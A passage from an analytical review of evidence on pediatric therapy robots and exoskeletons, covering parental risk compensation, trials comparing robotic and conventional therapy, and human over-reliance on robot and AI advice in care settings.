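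Parents who believed more strongly that the gear prevents injuries showed this effect more strongly. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing the link Borenstein and colleagues need between an adult's trust in a device and the risk the adult accepts for a child.

The parents were only predicting what they would allow, and because each answered both with and without gear, they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A second study avoided this guessing by randomly assigning 151 mothers and their children to see risky activities either with or without safety equipment. Mothers who saw the equipment again said they would allow more risk. The children's estimates of the risks they would take did not differ significantly between the two groups.

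Children may take more risks when they wear safety gear. Morrongiello and Walpole filmed children aged 7 to 12 on an obstacle course, once in safety gear and once without it. In the gear, the children ran faster and behaved more recklessly. The researchers counted falls, trips and bumps as reckless behavior. Bulky pads might have caused some of these, but they are unlikely to have made the children faster. A child in an exoskeleton might therefore take more risks while her parents watch her less closely.

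Allowing more risk is sometimes reasonable. Some research suggests that bicycle helmets reduce head injuries by as much as 80%, so a child who wears one and rides a little faster is probably still much safer. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reports mixed findings in the wider literature. Some studies found that cyclists rode faster in helmets and others did not, while a meta-analysis of earlier studies found that helmets reduced injuries and had few harmful effects.

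Parents can also own safety equipment without trusting it too much. Parents of children under five who were interviewed for *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home* did not regard stair gates, safety locks and similar equipment as infallible or as a replacement for other precautions. Some spoke differently about child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. Perhaps people watch less when a device seems to remove the danger completely, and an exoskeleton that has held a child up for weeks could give that impression.

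### How far this carries over to therapy robots

Caregivers' reasons for leaving a child probably carry over best to therapy sessions with a robot. A phone call or a crying sibling can interrupt a session as easily as a bath. *Pediatric hospital visits for unintentional drowning in bathtubs in Central Texas, USA* covers bathtub drownings in general and finds that more than a third of caregivers were fetching a towel or clothes when their supervision lapsed. These caregivers may not have over-trusted anything. The finding fits the view that supervision often fails because of how people arrange the task, and it suggests that parents should have everything they need within reach before the session starts.

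The possible explanation for the higher risk in younger babies may apply even more strongly to exoskeletons. An exoskeleton makes it possible for a parent to leave a child standing in the middle of a room when the child could not otherwise stand, whatever the parent believes about the device.

Straps could have a similar effect. When the American regulator considered how to keep babies in their bath seats, Moore warned in CPSC (2001) that strapping them in might encourage some caregivers to stay away even longer. A child has to be strapped into an exoskeleton or gait trainer, so her family may feel that she is unlikely to come to harm.

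The dangers of assistive devices differ from those of bath seats, though. Some children in a gait trainer can call for help, whereas a drowning baby makes no noise. But a child could fall during an absence far shorter than the six-minute average in the bath-seat deaths. A powered device can also carry a child towards the stairs or keep moving a leg that hurts, while a bath seat stays where the adult puts it. Any protection that bath seats gave came from holding the baby still, which a moving device cannot do. A better precedent may be the baby walker that stops automatically at the edge of a step, because it protects a child even when nobody is looking. The regulator's chairman, Ann Brown, praised this kind of walker in the same 2001 document.

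Parents may also treat an expensive machine differently from a plastic seat that cost $10 to $16. Exoskeleton suppliers can require parents to pass a training course, and those who have done so may supervise more carefully. But they may also assume that a medical device that costs as much as a car must be safe.

Far too few therapy robots are in use for their safety record to be reassuring. Consumers Union cites an average of 8.8 deaths a year in bath seats between 1994 and 2003, when Americans had about two million in use. At that rate, a thousand therapy robots would be involved in about one death every 227 years. Even if they were twenty times as dangerous as bath seats, more than a decade could easily pass before the first death.

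## Whether families choose a robot when another option is as good

Borenstein and colleagues worried that parents may pick a robotic device over an equivalent or superior treatment "simply because they perceive the robot as being better".

That reason is hard to show, because families have many others. The clinic with the robot may be nearer or have a shorter waiting list. The child may enjoy the robot, and children who enjoy their therapy are more likely to continue it. A physiotherapist may recommend it because she cannot bend over and move children's legs by hand all day. None of these reasons requires a false belief. Even if families chose at random between two equally good treatments, about half would choose the robot.

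If the options are equal in results, price and risk, the child loses nothing when her parents pick the robot, even for a silly reason. A preference for robots does harm only when it is strong enough that parents choose one despite a real disadvantage, such as a worse result or a much higher price.

### Robotic and ordinary gait training

Researchers have compared robotic with ordinary gait training mostly in children with cerebral palsy. *Overground Gait Training With a Wearable Robot in Children With Cerebral Palsy* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger trials, which randomly assigned 90 children aged 6 to 15 at five Korean rehabilitation centres to walk in a wearable robot or to have one-to-one physiotherapy focused on walking. Both groups had 18 half-hour sessions over six weeks, and 78 children finished.

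The main outcome was the Gross Motor Function Measure, a percentage score for movements such as standing, walking and climbing. The robot group improved by 2.64 points more than the physiotherapy group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 4.78. Clinicians regard a gain of one or two points as important, so the true advantage could be important or too small to notice. The robot group did not walk significantly faster or farther than the others.

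The article reports inconsistent results on a shorter version of the same test. The robot's advantage is 2.52 points in the text and 1.31 in the table, but the group averages in that table imply that the physiotherapy group improved slightly more.

Children in the robot took an average of 998 steps per session, compared with 213 in physiotherapy. The researchers had matched the two groups on time in therapy but not on the amount of walking. If the extra steps explain the better score, a simpler machine that allowed as many steps might have worked as well.

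Other trials give some support to this idea. *Efficacy of Robot-Assisted Gait Therapy Compared to Conventional Therapy or Treadmill Training* (Cortés-Pérez, González-González and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 trials with 413 children. Robot-assisted therapy had better results than conventional therapy on walking speed, by 0.56 of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.03 to 1.1), and on a score for walking, running and jumping. It did not have better results than treadmill training. Its pooled advantage over conventional therapy in walking distance was two standard deviations (interval 0.36 to 3.65), which is too large and too imprecise to take at face value.

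In all 15 trials, the children and their therapists could tell who was using a robot. A therapist who expects more from the robot may encourage the child more, and the child may try harder. Part of the robot's measured advantage could therefore come from the belief that it works better, which would make the trials a less reliable guide for families deciding whether to use one.

Choi and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Conner and colleagues that found no significant advantage for robots over the same amount of standard care. *Locomotor and robotic assistive gait training for children with cerebral palsy* reports a randomised trial in which adding a robot to locomotor training did not significantly improve movement in children who could walk only a little or not at all.

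Treadmill training is therefore the option most likely to be as good as a robot. Ordinary physiotherapy may be slightly worse than a robot on some measures, so parents who prefer the robot may be right.

### Autism therapy with a robot or a therapist

Trials of social robots have produced a more explicit claim that the options are equally good. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reported two randomised trials of training in imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person).

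In a clinic, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had 12 sessions. The researchers described the outcomes of robot-assisted and conventional therapy as equivalent, but the children were more engaged with the robot. The researchers then tried a simpler set-up, suitable for schools and homes, with 63 slightly older children. After five sessions, the outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

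Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted sessions. The trials therefore compared a therapist alone with a therapist who had a robot, and they provide no evidence that a family could use a robot in place of a therapist.

The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) mentions two further complications. Neither trial had a group of children who received no therapy, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from growing older or getting used to the tests, and equivalence alone doesn't show that either treatment works. In the trial of the simpler set-up, children also imitated the robot better than they imitated a person, although parents presumably want their child to learn from people.

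In some smaller trials, children improved more with a robot. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* compared 12 weekly sessions with NAO, a small humanoid robot, to standard speech therapy in 37 children who spoke very little. The NAO group improved more in verbal communication. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, describes another study in which children gained more from a robot programme than from a comparable one led by a human therapist.

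A trial with dogs had the opposite result. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, gave 24 children with autism or Down syndrome five sessions with a live dog and 21 children five similar sessions with a robot dog. Another 20 had no treatment. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, the children who met the live dog gained more in emotional attunement and regulation than either other group. However, some children responded strongly to the robot, and their parents would have had good reason to choose it.

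Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, rate the trial evidence for some robot-assisted approaches as the strongest among the AI-based autism therapies they reviewed. But they note that many studies of such therapies are small and have short follow-up. How a robot compares with the alternative seems to depend on the child, the skill and the alternative.

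### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A difference is statistically significant when it is larger than chance alone would easily produce. A small trial can miss a large difference, because chance can produce large differences between small groups. To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions.

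The following results illustrate the difference. A positive number favours the robot.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross motor function just after training (Choi and colleagues) | 2.64 points | 0.50 to 4.78 | The robot is better, though perhaps by very little |
| Distance walked in six minutes, just after training (same trial) | −8.1 m | −26.1 to 9.8 | Physiotherapy may be better, or the two may be equal |
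| Distance walked in six minutes, four weeks later (same trial) | 1.4 m | −16.5 to 19.3 | The two are about equal, if less than 20 m does not matter |
| Social and communication skills in autistic children, five trials pooled | 0.45 standard deviations | −0.52 to 1.42 | Almost nothing |

The 20-metre margin in the table is the bottom of the range that Choi and colleagues give for a meaningful change in this walking test. The result four weeks after training is only just within that margin and would not show equivalence under a stricter margin of 15 metres.

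The autism figures come from *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis that included 151 children in these five trials. The result was not significant, but the interval runs from a substantial disadvantage for the robot to a very large advantage, so it does not show that robots and the alternatives perform equally well.

David and colleagues' trials are also small for a claim of equivalence. If 69 children were split evenly into two groups, the 95% confidence interval from a simple comparison of their final scores would extend nearly half a standard deviation on either side of the result. Adjusting for each child's starting level would narrow the interval, but a difference that parents would care about could still go unnoticed.

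*Robot-Assisted Arm Training versus Therapist-Mediated Training after Stroke* pooled eight trials that measured social participation in 849 adults who had had a stroke. Participation was 0.06 of a standard deviation worse with robot training than with therapist-led training, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.08. The reviewers concluded that robot training was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than their chosen margin.

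In the four trials where patients received only robot training, the difference was −0.11, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.04, and this time the reviewers could not show non-inferiority. Neither this difference nor the earlier one was statistically significant, so significance alone would not distinguish the two results. The weaker result comes from patients whose robot replaced the therapist, which is the choice Borenstein and colleagues worry about.

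### What parents look for in a therapy

No study appears to have given parents a choice between a robot and an equally good alternative. The 25-question exoskeleton survey by Borenstein and colleagues did not include another treatment as an option for the parents.

Researchers interviewed the parents of five children in a trial of robotic gait training and found that they valued walking highly, especially walking "correctly", and kept looking for the next promising therapy. In interviews reported by LER Magazine, parents of children with cerebral palsy said they would try anything they could afford and manage, including treatments they called "quackery". One mother said that parents "are all searching for a cure" and that nobody wants to feel they did too little for their child.

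This resembles the emotional investment that Borenstein and colleagues describe. But a parent who will try anything would probably add the robot to the physiotherapy rather than choose between them, and next year she might add a diet or a new drug. She may be attracted to a treatment because it is new, and a robot is new only for a while.

Parents who want their child to walk correctly may also prefer a robot because it guides the legs through a regular pattern. Choi and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. Four weeks after training, the change in an index of how normal the children's gait looked was 6.5 points better in the robot group than in the physiotherapy group, although nearly half of that gap came from a fall in the physiotherapy group's average. Galloway's *Robotic gait training doesn’t wow young patients with CP*, however, describes a study of five children aged 8 to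 11 who seemed less enthusiastic about a "normal" gait than parents and therapists often are.

Trials in which parents know their child's treatment also provide some indirect evidence. Choi and colleagues asked parents or other caregivers to report on their children's everyday abilities. If parents generally thought robots were superior, those whose children had trained in one might have reported better mobility. But the difference in mobility between the groups was 0.10 on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −1.98 to 2.18. The robot group did score higher on taking responsibility in daily life, but enthusiasm about a walking robot seems unlikely to explain that result.

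The dropouts also hint that parents did not join the trial mainly to get the robot. Eight children dropped out of the robot group and four out of the physiotherapy group, and we would expect more to leave the physiotherapy group if their parents had joined for the robot. This evidence is weak because the numbers are tiny and COVID-19 infections caused half of the twelve dropouts. The dog trial by Van Der Steen and colleagues also relied on questionnaires for parents, and the robot dog had no obvious advantage from being a robot.

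However, all of these parents had agreed to have their child's treatment assigned at random. Parents who would accept only a robot might have refused to take part.

### Why surveys give opposite answers

Surveys can make people look eager for robots or hostile to them. In *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting*, Kabacińska, Teng and Robillard (2025) showed parents a video of a social robot that might entertain children in a hospital waiting room. Most of the 56 parents surveyed were women. Of the parents who answered, 84% reacted positively. Ninety-three percent saw distracting a child from pain as a potential benefit.

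In *People are warming up to robots at work*, Hale (2026) reports that most people say they do not want a robot to care for them. Support for robots in workplaces is growing, but people have little confidence in them for jobs that require empathy.

The two findings are compatible. Someone who imagines a robot caring for them probably imagines it replacing a nurse, but a toy that distracts a bored child for twenty minutes doesn't replace any of her care. Most parents in the hospital survey wanted a research assistant to introduce the robot and then let their child play with it, so they were not thinking of it as a replacement for staff.

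Neither survey tests Borenstein and colleagues' claim, because neither gave people a choice between a robot and something equally good. Liking a robot doesn't mean a parent would choose it over a therapist, and a parent who dislikes the idea of robot care might still choose an exoskeleton, which she may think of as equipment, like a wheelchair.

Robot-assisted surgery looks like a closer parallel, since a patient can often have the same operation with or without the robot. The Accenture survey that Woods cites found that 36% of patients would consent to it, but this measures willingness, not whether they would choose it over the same operation without the robot. Some of those who refused may have pictured a machine operating by itself, although a surgeon normally controls it.

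### How makers sell a robot

Advertising could create a preference for robots even among parents who started without one. One example is the pitch for Moxie, a companion robot from the American company Embodied. Moxie talked with children aged 5 to 10 to help them with social and emotional skills. It cost $1,000 plus a recurring fee of $39, according to Fortune (2022). Embodied's Pirjanian told the magazine that one session of therapy can cost $600 to $700, so "two to three sessions with Moxie would pay for itself".

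The cost comparison favors Moxie only if a session with it helps a child as much as a session with a therapist, and the prices are not evidence of that. Parents who accepted the argument would make a different mistake from the one Borenstein and colleagues describe. They would think the robot just as good as a therapist and much cheaper, rather than better, and the low price might stop them from asking for evidence. But for families who cannot get a therapist at any price, the fair comparison is between Moxie and no therapy at all.

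### What a poor choice can cost

Borenstein and colleagues feared that enthusiasm would lead people to adopt robots prematurely. Robotic gait training spread while researchers were still arguing about its benefits. Lefmann, Russo and Hillier (2017), in *The effectiveness of robotic-assisted gait training for paediatric gait disorders*, wrote that the devices were expensive and that families and clinicians needed to know whether they were worthwhile. Chmara, Brazevič and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term robot-assisted gait training in patients with cerebral palsy*, noted that clinics were increasingly using the training, but that evidence on when meaningful changes appear and how long they last was still limited. Their study followed 211 patients through a two-year programme to describe how their walking changed, not to compare the robot with another therapy.

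Adopting a new device early can be reasonable, because clinics have to use it before anyone can learn how well it works, but it is a mistake when a family gives up a better treatment to make room for the robot. A child has limited time and energy for therapy, and she cannot get back a year of growth spent on the less effective option. This harm would not appear in an injury record. Choi and colleagues reported no falls, pain or skin damage among the children who trained in the robot, but they would have reported the same if the robot had not helped the children at all.

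A family that borrows 49,900 euros for an Explorer MB may have little money left for physiotherapy, a ramp or a lighter wheelchair. One parent in the exoskeleton survey mentioned "The Hidden Burden of Exoskeletons for the Disabled", which Borenstein and colleagues took to be an article in *The Atlantic*. The article argued that exoskeletons may draw attention and resources away from making cities accessible.

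A family that comes to depend on a robot also depends on its maker. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, announced in 2024 that it was closing. The robot ran on outside servers that the company could no longer pay for, so every family stood to lose it at about the same time. Moxie had been on sale for four years and by then cost $799, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*.

Children became very upset. In *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?*, Rowlands (2026) quotes Sara Harrison's report in *MIT Technology Review*, in which a parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated". Another parent hoped the company would give them a few days to say goodbye.

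Children also miss human therapists who leave, but a departing therapist can prepare the child for the change, and the clinic can usually find another who knows the same methods and can read the child's notes. Another company could not easily take over a Moxie after its servers shut down.

The qualities that make a robot attractive may also make losing it harder. Kabacińska and colleagues describe an earlier hospital study that compared a robot with a similar-looking character on a screen and a teddy bear. Children showed the most joy with the robot and were also the most upset when they had to part with it. A parent who sees that joy has a good reason to choose the robot, but should probably ask what happens to it if the company fails.

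Buyers had some warning when Embodied launched Moxie, because IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* pointed out that several makers of social home robots had already shut down after poor sales. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) argues that laws have not kept pace with the technology and do not fully cover companion robots for children. Families therefore cannot count on a regulator to make a failing company keep its robots working.

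### How to isolate the effect of the word "robot"

An experiment could test the claim by giving parents identical information under different labels, much as Logg and colleagues did with advice. Parents of children with cerebral palsy would read about two walking therapies with the same results, cost, session length, side effects and time with a therapist. Half the parents would read that one therapy uses a "robotic gait trainer". The other half would see the same photograph and figures, but the text would call the device a "motorised walking frame". If more parents chose that therapy when the device was called robotic, only the label could explain the difference.

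The researchers should also vary whether the device is new or has been in use for twenty years. In interviews, parents described searching for the next promising therapy, so without this comparison the researchers could not tell whether families chose a robot because they like robots or because it was new.

Such a study would need nearly 400 parents for each label to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who choose the device. With the 97 parents in the exoskeleton survey, it could reliably detect only an effect of more than 25 percentage points.

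Next, the researchers could gradually improve the other therapy until parents were evenly split between the two. Suppose this happened when the other therapy improved gross motor function by five points and the robot by three. Parents would then be giving up two points to get the robot, which is about as much as clinicians consider an important gain. If parents were evenly split when the other therapy was only half a point better, their preference for the robot would hardly matter.

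People may choose differently in a hypothetical case than they do for their own child, so a clinic that offers both therapies could repeat the test with families on its waiting list. It could show half of the families the trial results before they choose, and the other half only after they have made a provisional choice. If many families in the second group then switched away from the robot, giving families a single page of figures would be a simple remedy.

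## Whether people let a robot decide routine matters of care

Once a family or clinic has a robot, someone must decide in each session how much to leave to it. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a physician whose patient shows discomfort partway through twenty repetitions with an exoskeleton. The physician can stop the session or assume that "the machine knows best".

Someone chose the number twenty before the session began, so the exoskeleton in this example did not really decide anything. A physician who lets the program continue may be trusting the colleague who wrote it. A robot therapy coach that sets the length of a session itself is a clearer example of a machine making a decision.

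Stopping can also be the wrong choice, because exercise is often uncomfortable and a child who stops at the first complaint gets less practice. In the Korean gait trial, children may have done better because of the extra steps they took in the robot. A parent who hates to see her daughter struggle may end sessions too early, and a robot that carries on could correct for that.

But the physician can also pause and ask the patient where it hurts. That takes a minute, while eight more repetitions could strain a muscle. Someone who doesn't pause has made a mistake, even if the remaining repetitions turn out to be harmless.

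### Why small decisions are easy to hand over

Routine decisions come up often, seem unimportant and are tiring to check. Suppose a robot reminds a family about a medicine three times a day, and one reminder in 500 is wrong. If checking each reminder against the packet takes a minute, the family would spend about 18 hours a year checking, or more than eight hours for each error found. Few families would keep that up, and stopping isn't obviously foolish.

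Some decisions are also hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A parent can check the instructions on a medicine packet, but has no similar reference for how many repetitions a particular child should do on a given day. If she doubts the robot's number, she can rely only on the child's behaviour and her own judgement.

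### A robot and a memory disagree about a medicine

*Who Should I Believe?*, by Hong Wang and three colleagues at Uppsala University, reports the experiment closest to a routine care decision at home. The researchers showed 176 adults a video, filmed from a fictional user's point of view, in which a talking robot called Furhat manages a family's health care. The user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the medication being due at 5 pm.

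The participants imagined that they were the user and chose what to do. Most of them, 113, would take the medicine at four, the robot's time. Another 53 would take it at five, one would not take it, and nine gave some other answer. Participants also said what they thought had most likely caused the disagreement, and the table shows the four most common explanations.

| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | Participants | Would follow the robot |
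|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| Something was wrong with the robot or its information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

People's choices depended heavily on what they thought had gone wrong, so they were evidently not following the robot blindly. The most worrying answers came from the 28 people who suspected that the robot or another person had caused the problem and would still take the medicine at four. Even some of these answers may have been sensible, since a partner might have changed the time because the doctor had.

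The researchers varied the robot's manner by having it greet the user, recall earlier conversations and show empathy for some participants, but this made no significant difference to participants' decisions. They also varied how much the robot explained. One version only stated the time, while the other cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account.

The explanation changed whom people blamed. The share who blamed the user was 50% with the robot that explained nothing and 22% with the robot that explained itself. The share who blamed somebody else in the household or another outsider was 5% without the explanation and 35% with it. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether people followed the robot. Of the 88 people in each group, 61 followed the robot that gave no explanation and 52 followed the one that did.

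Despite that result, explanations may still affect what people do. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in the opposite direction to 24 points. A simple calculation also suggests that some people did change their decision. If people who gave the same cause had been equally likely to follow either robot, the shift in blame alone would have cut the number of followers from about 63 to about 50. The actual numbers were close, at 61 and 52.

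A larger problem is that the study never established whether four or five was the right time. Suppose the robot's schedule is right 95% of the time and the user's memory 90%, their errors are unrelated, and one of them is right whenever they disagree. The robot would then be right in 68% of disagreements, and everyone should follow it. If the rates were reversed, the robot would be right in only 32%, and everyone should rely on their own memory. Participants knew neither rate. The study therefore shows that people relied on the robot, but not that they over-trusted it.

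The participants' ratings were also inconclusive. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who followed the robot rated their trust in its performance at 4.7 on average, and those who followed the memory rated it at 4.3. The difference was not significant.

The memory in the video also belonged to somebody else, and people doubt a stranger's memory much more easily than their own, particularly when nobody has to take a pill. The experiment did not compare the robot with a phone reminder, a printed schedule or a reminder from a husband. If people would defer to those just as often, the result has little to do with robots.

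The researchers suggest that people followed the robot partly because accepting an instruction takes less effort than checking it. This is plausible at home but hard to test with a video, because the participants had no packet to read or pharmacist to call.

### Clinicians who get wrong advice from a computer

Experiments on medical images avoid the main weakness of the medication study, because the researchers know the right answer. These experiments involve software rather than robots, and their participants are professionals.

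After the twenty-repetitions example, Borenstein and colleagues warned that clinicians who use automated systems can overlook certain cancers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the experiment behind that warning. Fifty professionals had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without. The original study had found that the software had no significant effect on the average number of cancers readers caught.

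The re-analysis suggested that the software helped some readers and hurt others, which the average did not show. With the software, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. A typical reader in the top six would miss about two more of the 15 difficult cancers, while a typical reader among the other 44 would catch less than one extra cancer out of 45 easy ones.

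The software had correctly marked 37 of the easy cancers but only four of the difficult ones. A good reader who was unsure about a faint shadow may have been reassured when the software did not mark it, although the study did not show that this was the reason.

Luck may also explain why the best readers did worse with the software. Povyakalo and colleagues identified the six best readers by their scores without it, and some of them had probably scored above their usual level. These six caught 40% of the difficult cancers without the software and about 26% with it, while the other readers caught 29% without it. Top scorers tend to fall back towards the average when they repeat a test, even if nothing else changes. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much. However, they describe the analysis as exploratory and chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at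 the results, so the study is weak evidence for a general claim about clinicians who defer to machines.

A newer experiment gives much stronger support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

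When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. They could all see the image themselves, so this is a fairly clear case of automation bias. The figures do not show how often it happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly tolerate.

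The two mammography studies had different findings about who is most at risk. In the re-analysis, the best readers did worse with the computer's help, while in the later experiment performance fell most among the least experienced. The tools also differed. In the re-analysis, the software marked an area and left the reader to decide what the mark meant. In the later experiment, it suggested a category, which is a complete answer that a tired or uncertain person can simply accept. A robot coach that announces five more minutes of exercise also gives a complete answer, so the later experiment is probably the better guide to how parents would respond.

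Clinicians can also go wrong by failing to act. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A physician who sees the patient wince but continues because the program has eight repetitions left makes an error of commission, while one who never looks up because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. The first physician needs the confidence to overrule the machine, and the second needs to watch the patient.

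Computer advice can still help clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them worse than they were with no advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians to diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Whether deference does more good than harm depends on how often the advice is right, and nobody seems to have measured that for a robot that sets the length of a child's exercises.

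A physiotherapist also has an advantage over a radiologist, who looks at the same image as the software and often finds the same cancers hard to detect. The physiotherapist can see the child's face and hear her complain, which an exoskeleton that tracks only joint angles and forces cannot do. That is a good reason to give the child's distress more weight than the program.

### Trust after a robot makes a mistake

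An obvious mistake by a robot might lead people to stop deferring to it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson staged such mistakes with robots that physically help people. Ten younger adults at Carnegie Mellon University lay in a hospital bed while a robot wiped shaving cream off one leg. They also let a commercial feeding robot bring a spoon to their mouths, as did nine residents of an independent living facility, whose average age was 82.

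For each task, the robot worked properly three times and then made three errors over the next six attempts. Some errors were mild, such as an empty spoon. In the worst, the bathing robot's arm pressed down on the person's leg until the experimenters stopped it, and the feeding robot's spoon caught on the bowl and flung food at the person.

The younger adults' trust fell when the errors began. It stayed low with the feeding robot but returned almost to its starting level with the bathing robot, even though the errors continued. Wald and colleagues could not explain the recovery. Perhaps shaving cream on a mattress seemed less serious than food in one's lap.

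The older adults' trust in the feeding robot did not change significantly, perhaps because they may not have seen the robot's errors as mistakes. When asked afterwards whether the robot had done what they expected, only four of the nine mentioned a mistake, compared with eight of nine younger adults. The older adults also talked more about cost, acceptance and human company than about how well the robot worked. The groups were very small, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between them, so the study does not show that age makes people more forgiving.

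Medication errors seem to do more damage to trust. Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, describe a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly but still trusted it much less after it made a medication error.

In another study that Masala and Giorgi describe, a robot gave older adults advice about supplements. When it only provided information, they trusted it less for advice about medicines, but when it recommended particular supplements, they later trusted its recommendations of medicines for more severe conditions too. This is a little worrying because it suggests that people may extend trust from a minor matter to a more serious one without learning anything new about the robot's competence.

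People may also trust a robot less without changing what they do, as with the erratic robot in the experiment by Salem and colleagues. Wald and colleagues could not test this, because their participants had no control over the robots. A mother who trusts a robot coach less after it miscounts might watch it more closely, stop using it, or carry on as before.

### What parents and nurses say they would refuse

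Two 2026 studies suggest that parents and nurses want people, not machines, to make important decisions. Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues (2026), in *Between Hope and Skepticism*, interviewed 20 parents of chronically ill children in rural Iran about artificial intelligence in general, not robots. The children had conditions such as type 1 diabetes, asthma and epilepsy, and one had cerebral palsy. Many lived hours from a specialist.

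The parents welcomed reminders and alerts but wanted a doctor to make serious decisions. One mother thought AI could remind her about medicines or warn her about symptoms, but added, "I cannot trust a machine to make decisions that could affect their life".

Other parents' answers fit this division less well. One mother wanted a chatbot to guide her step by step in an emergency, when her child was struggling to breathe, until they reached the clinic. A father who insisted that no machine could replace the comfort a doctor gives also said that AI "might tell me what medication to give". These parents seem to care less about how serious the matter is than about whether a person eventually takes over.

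Another mother hoped that an app would warn her before her child's breathing got worse, so that she could avoid long trips to the city hospital. She presumably sees this as an alert, which is the kind of help parents accept. But if she stays at home because the app has not warned her, she is letting it decide the serious question of whether her child needs to go to hospital. If the app missed a problem, she would make an error of omission.

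Intensive care nurses set stricter limits. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) is based on seven focus groups with 38 nurses at two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed invented cases, including one in which an AI gives persuasive but misleading advice. They said they would check any recommendation against the patient before acting on it, and several pointed out that they would be responsible if it caused harm.

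One nurse said, "The robot should not enter the patient's room when I am not there." Another rejected robots that give medicines, at least for now, and a third would not trust AI with children because even a small mistake might kill a child. Yet the nurses were happy to give AI and robots work they saw as routine, including calculating medicine doses, provided that a nurse stayed in control.

A robot that miscalculates a dose can be as dangerous as one that gives the wrong dose. The nurse who receives the figure is a safeguard only if she can recognise that it is wrong. She would probably notice a dose ten times too high for an adult on a familiar drug, but a 30% error for a small child on an unfamiliar drug is much harder to spot.

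These nurses sound much less deferential than the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions, but the radiologists might have sounded just as careful in a focus group. Most of the nurses (92%) had rarely or never used AI for clinical problems, so they were predicting their behavior in a situation few of them had faced. It is easy to promise to check everything before a ward has used a system for six months without trouble. Sengul and colleagues state this limit clearly.

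The interviews are still useful evidence against one version of Borenstein and colleagues' worry, because few of these people think a machine knows best. If they end up deferring to one, the more likely causes are fatigue, habit and the effort of checking.

### Parents who already ask AI about their children

Studies of chatbots come closer to showing what parents do when a machine offers advice about a child. But all of them involve software that writes or speaks, not a robot that moves a child or leads her exercises, and most rely on parents' reports about themselves.

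For *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached* (2026), Erol and Erol collected written answers from 30 parents in Türkiye who had used generative AI for questions about a child under three. The parents asked about illness, development, behaviour and activities, and nearly half used AI daily. Some usually applied the advice directly, while others compared it with their own experience or asked a professional.

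In a second Turkish study, *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 first-time mothers of healthy babies under six months. The mothers used ChatGPT mostly for everyday matters such as sleep and feeding, and said they avoided it for serious or complex health problems.

One mother said of ChatGPT, "I trusted it more than the people around me." None of those people had a child younger than thirty, and she thought their advice was out of date, which may well have been true. Her remark sounds like perceived superiority, though she was comparing ChatGPT with her relatives, not with a paediatrician or with her own view of how her baby was doing.

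Several mothers turned to ChatGPT because they didn't want to bother a doctor again or because it was the middle of the night. This fits the argument about staffing better than the one about over-trust. A mother who could call a nurse at 3 am might rely on a chatbot much less, even if her opinion of it stayed the same.

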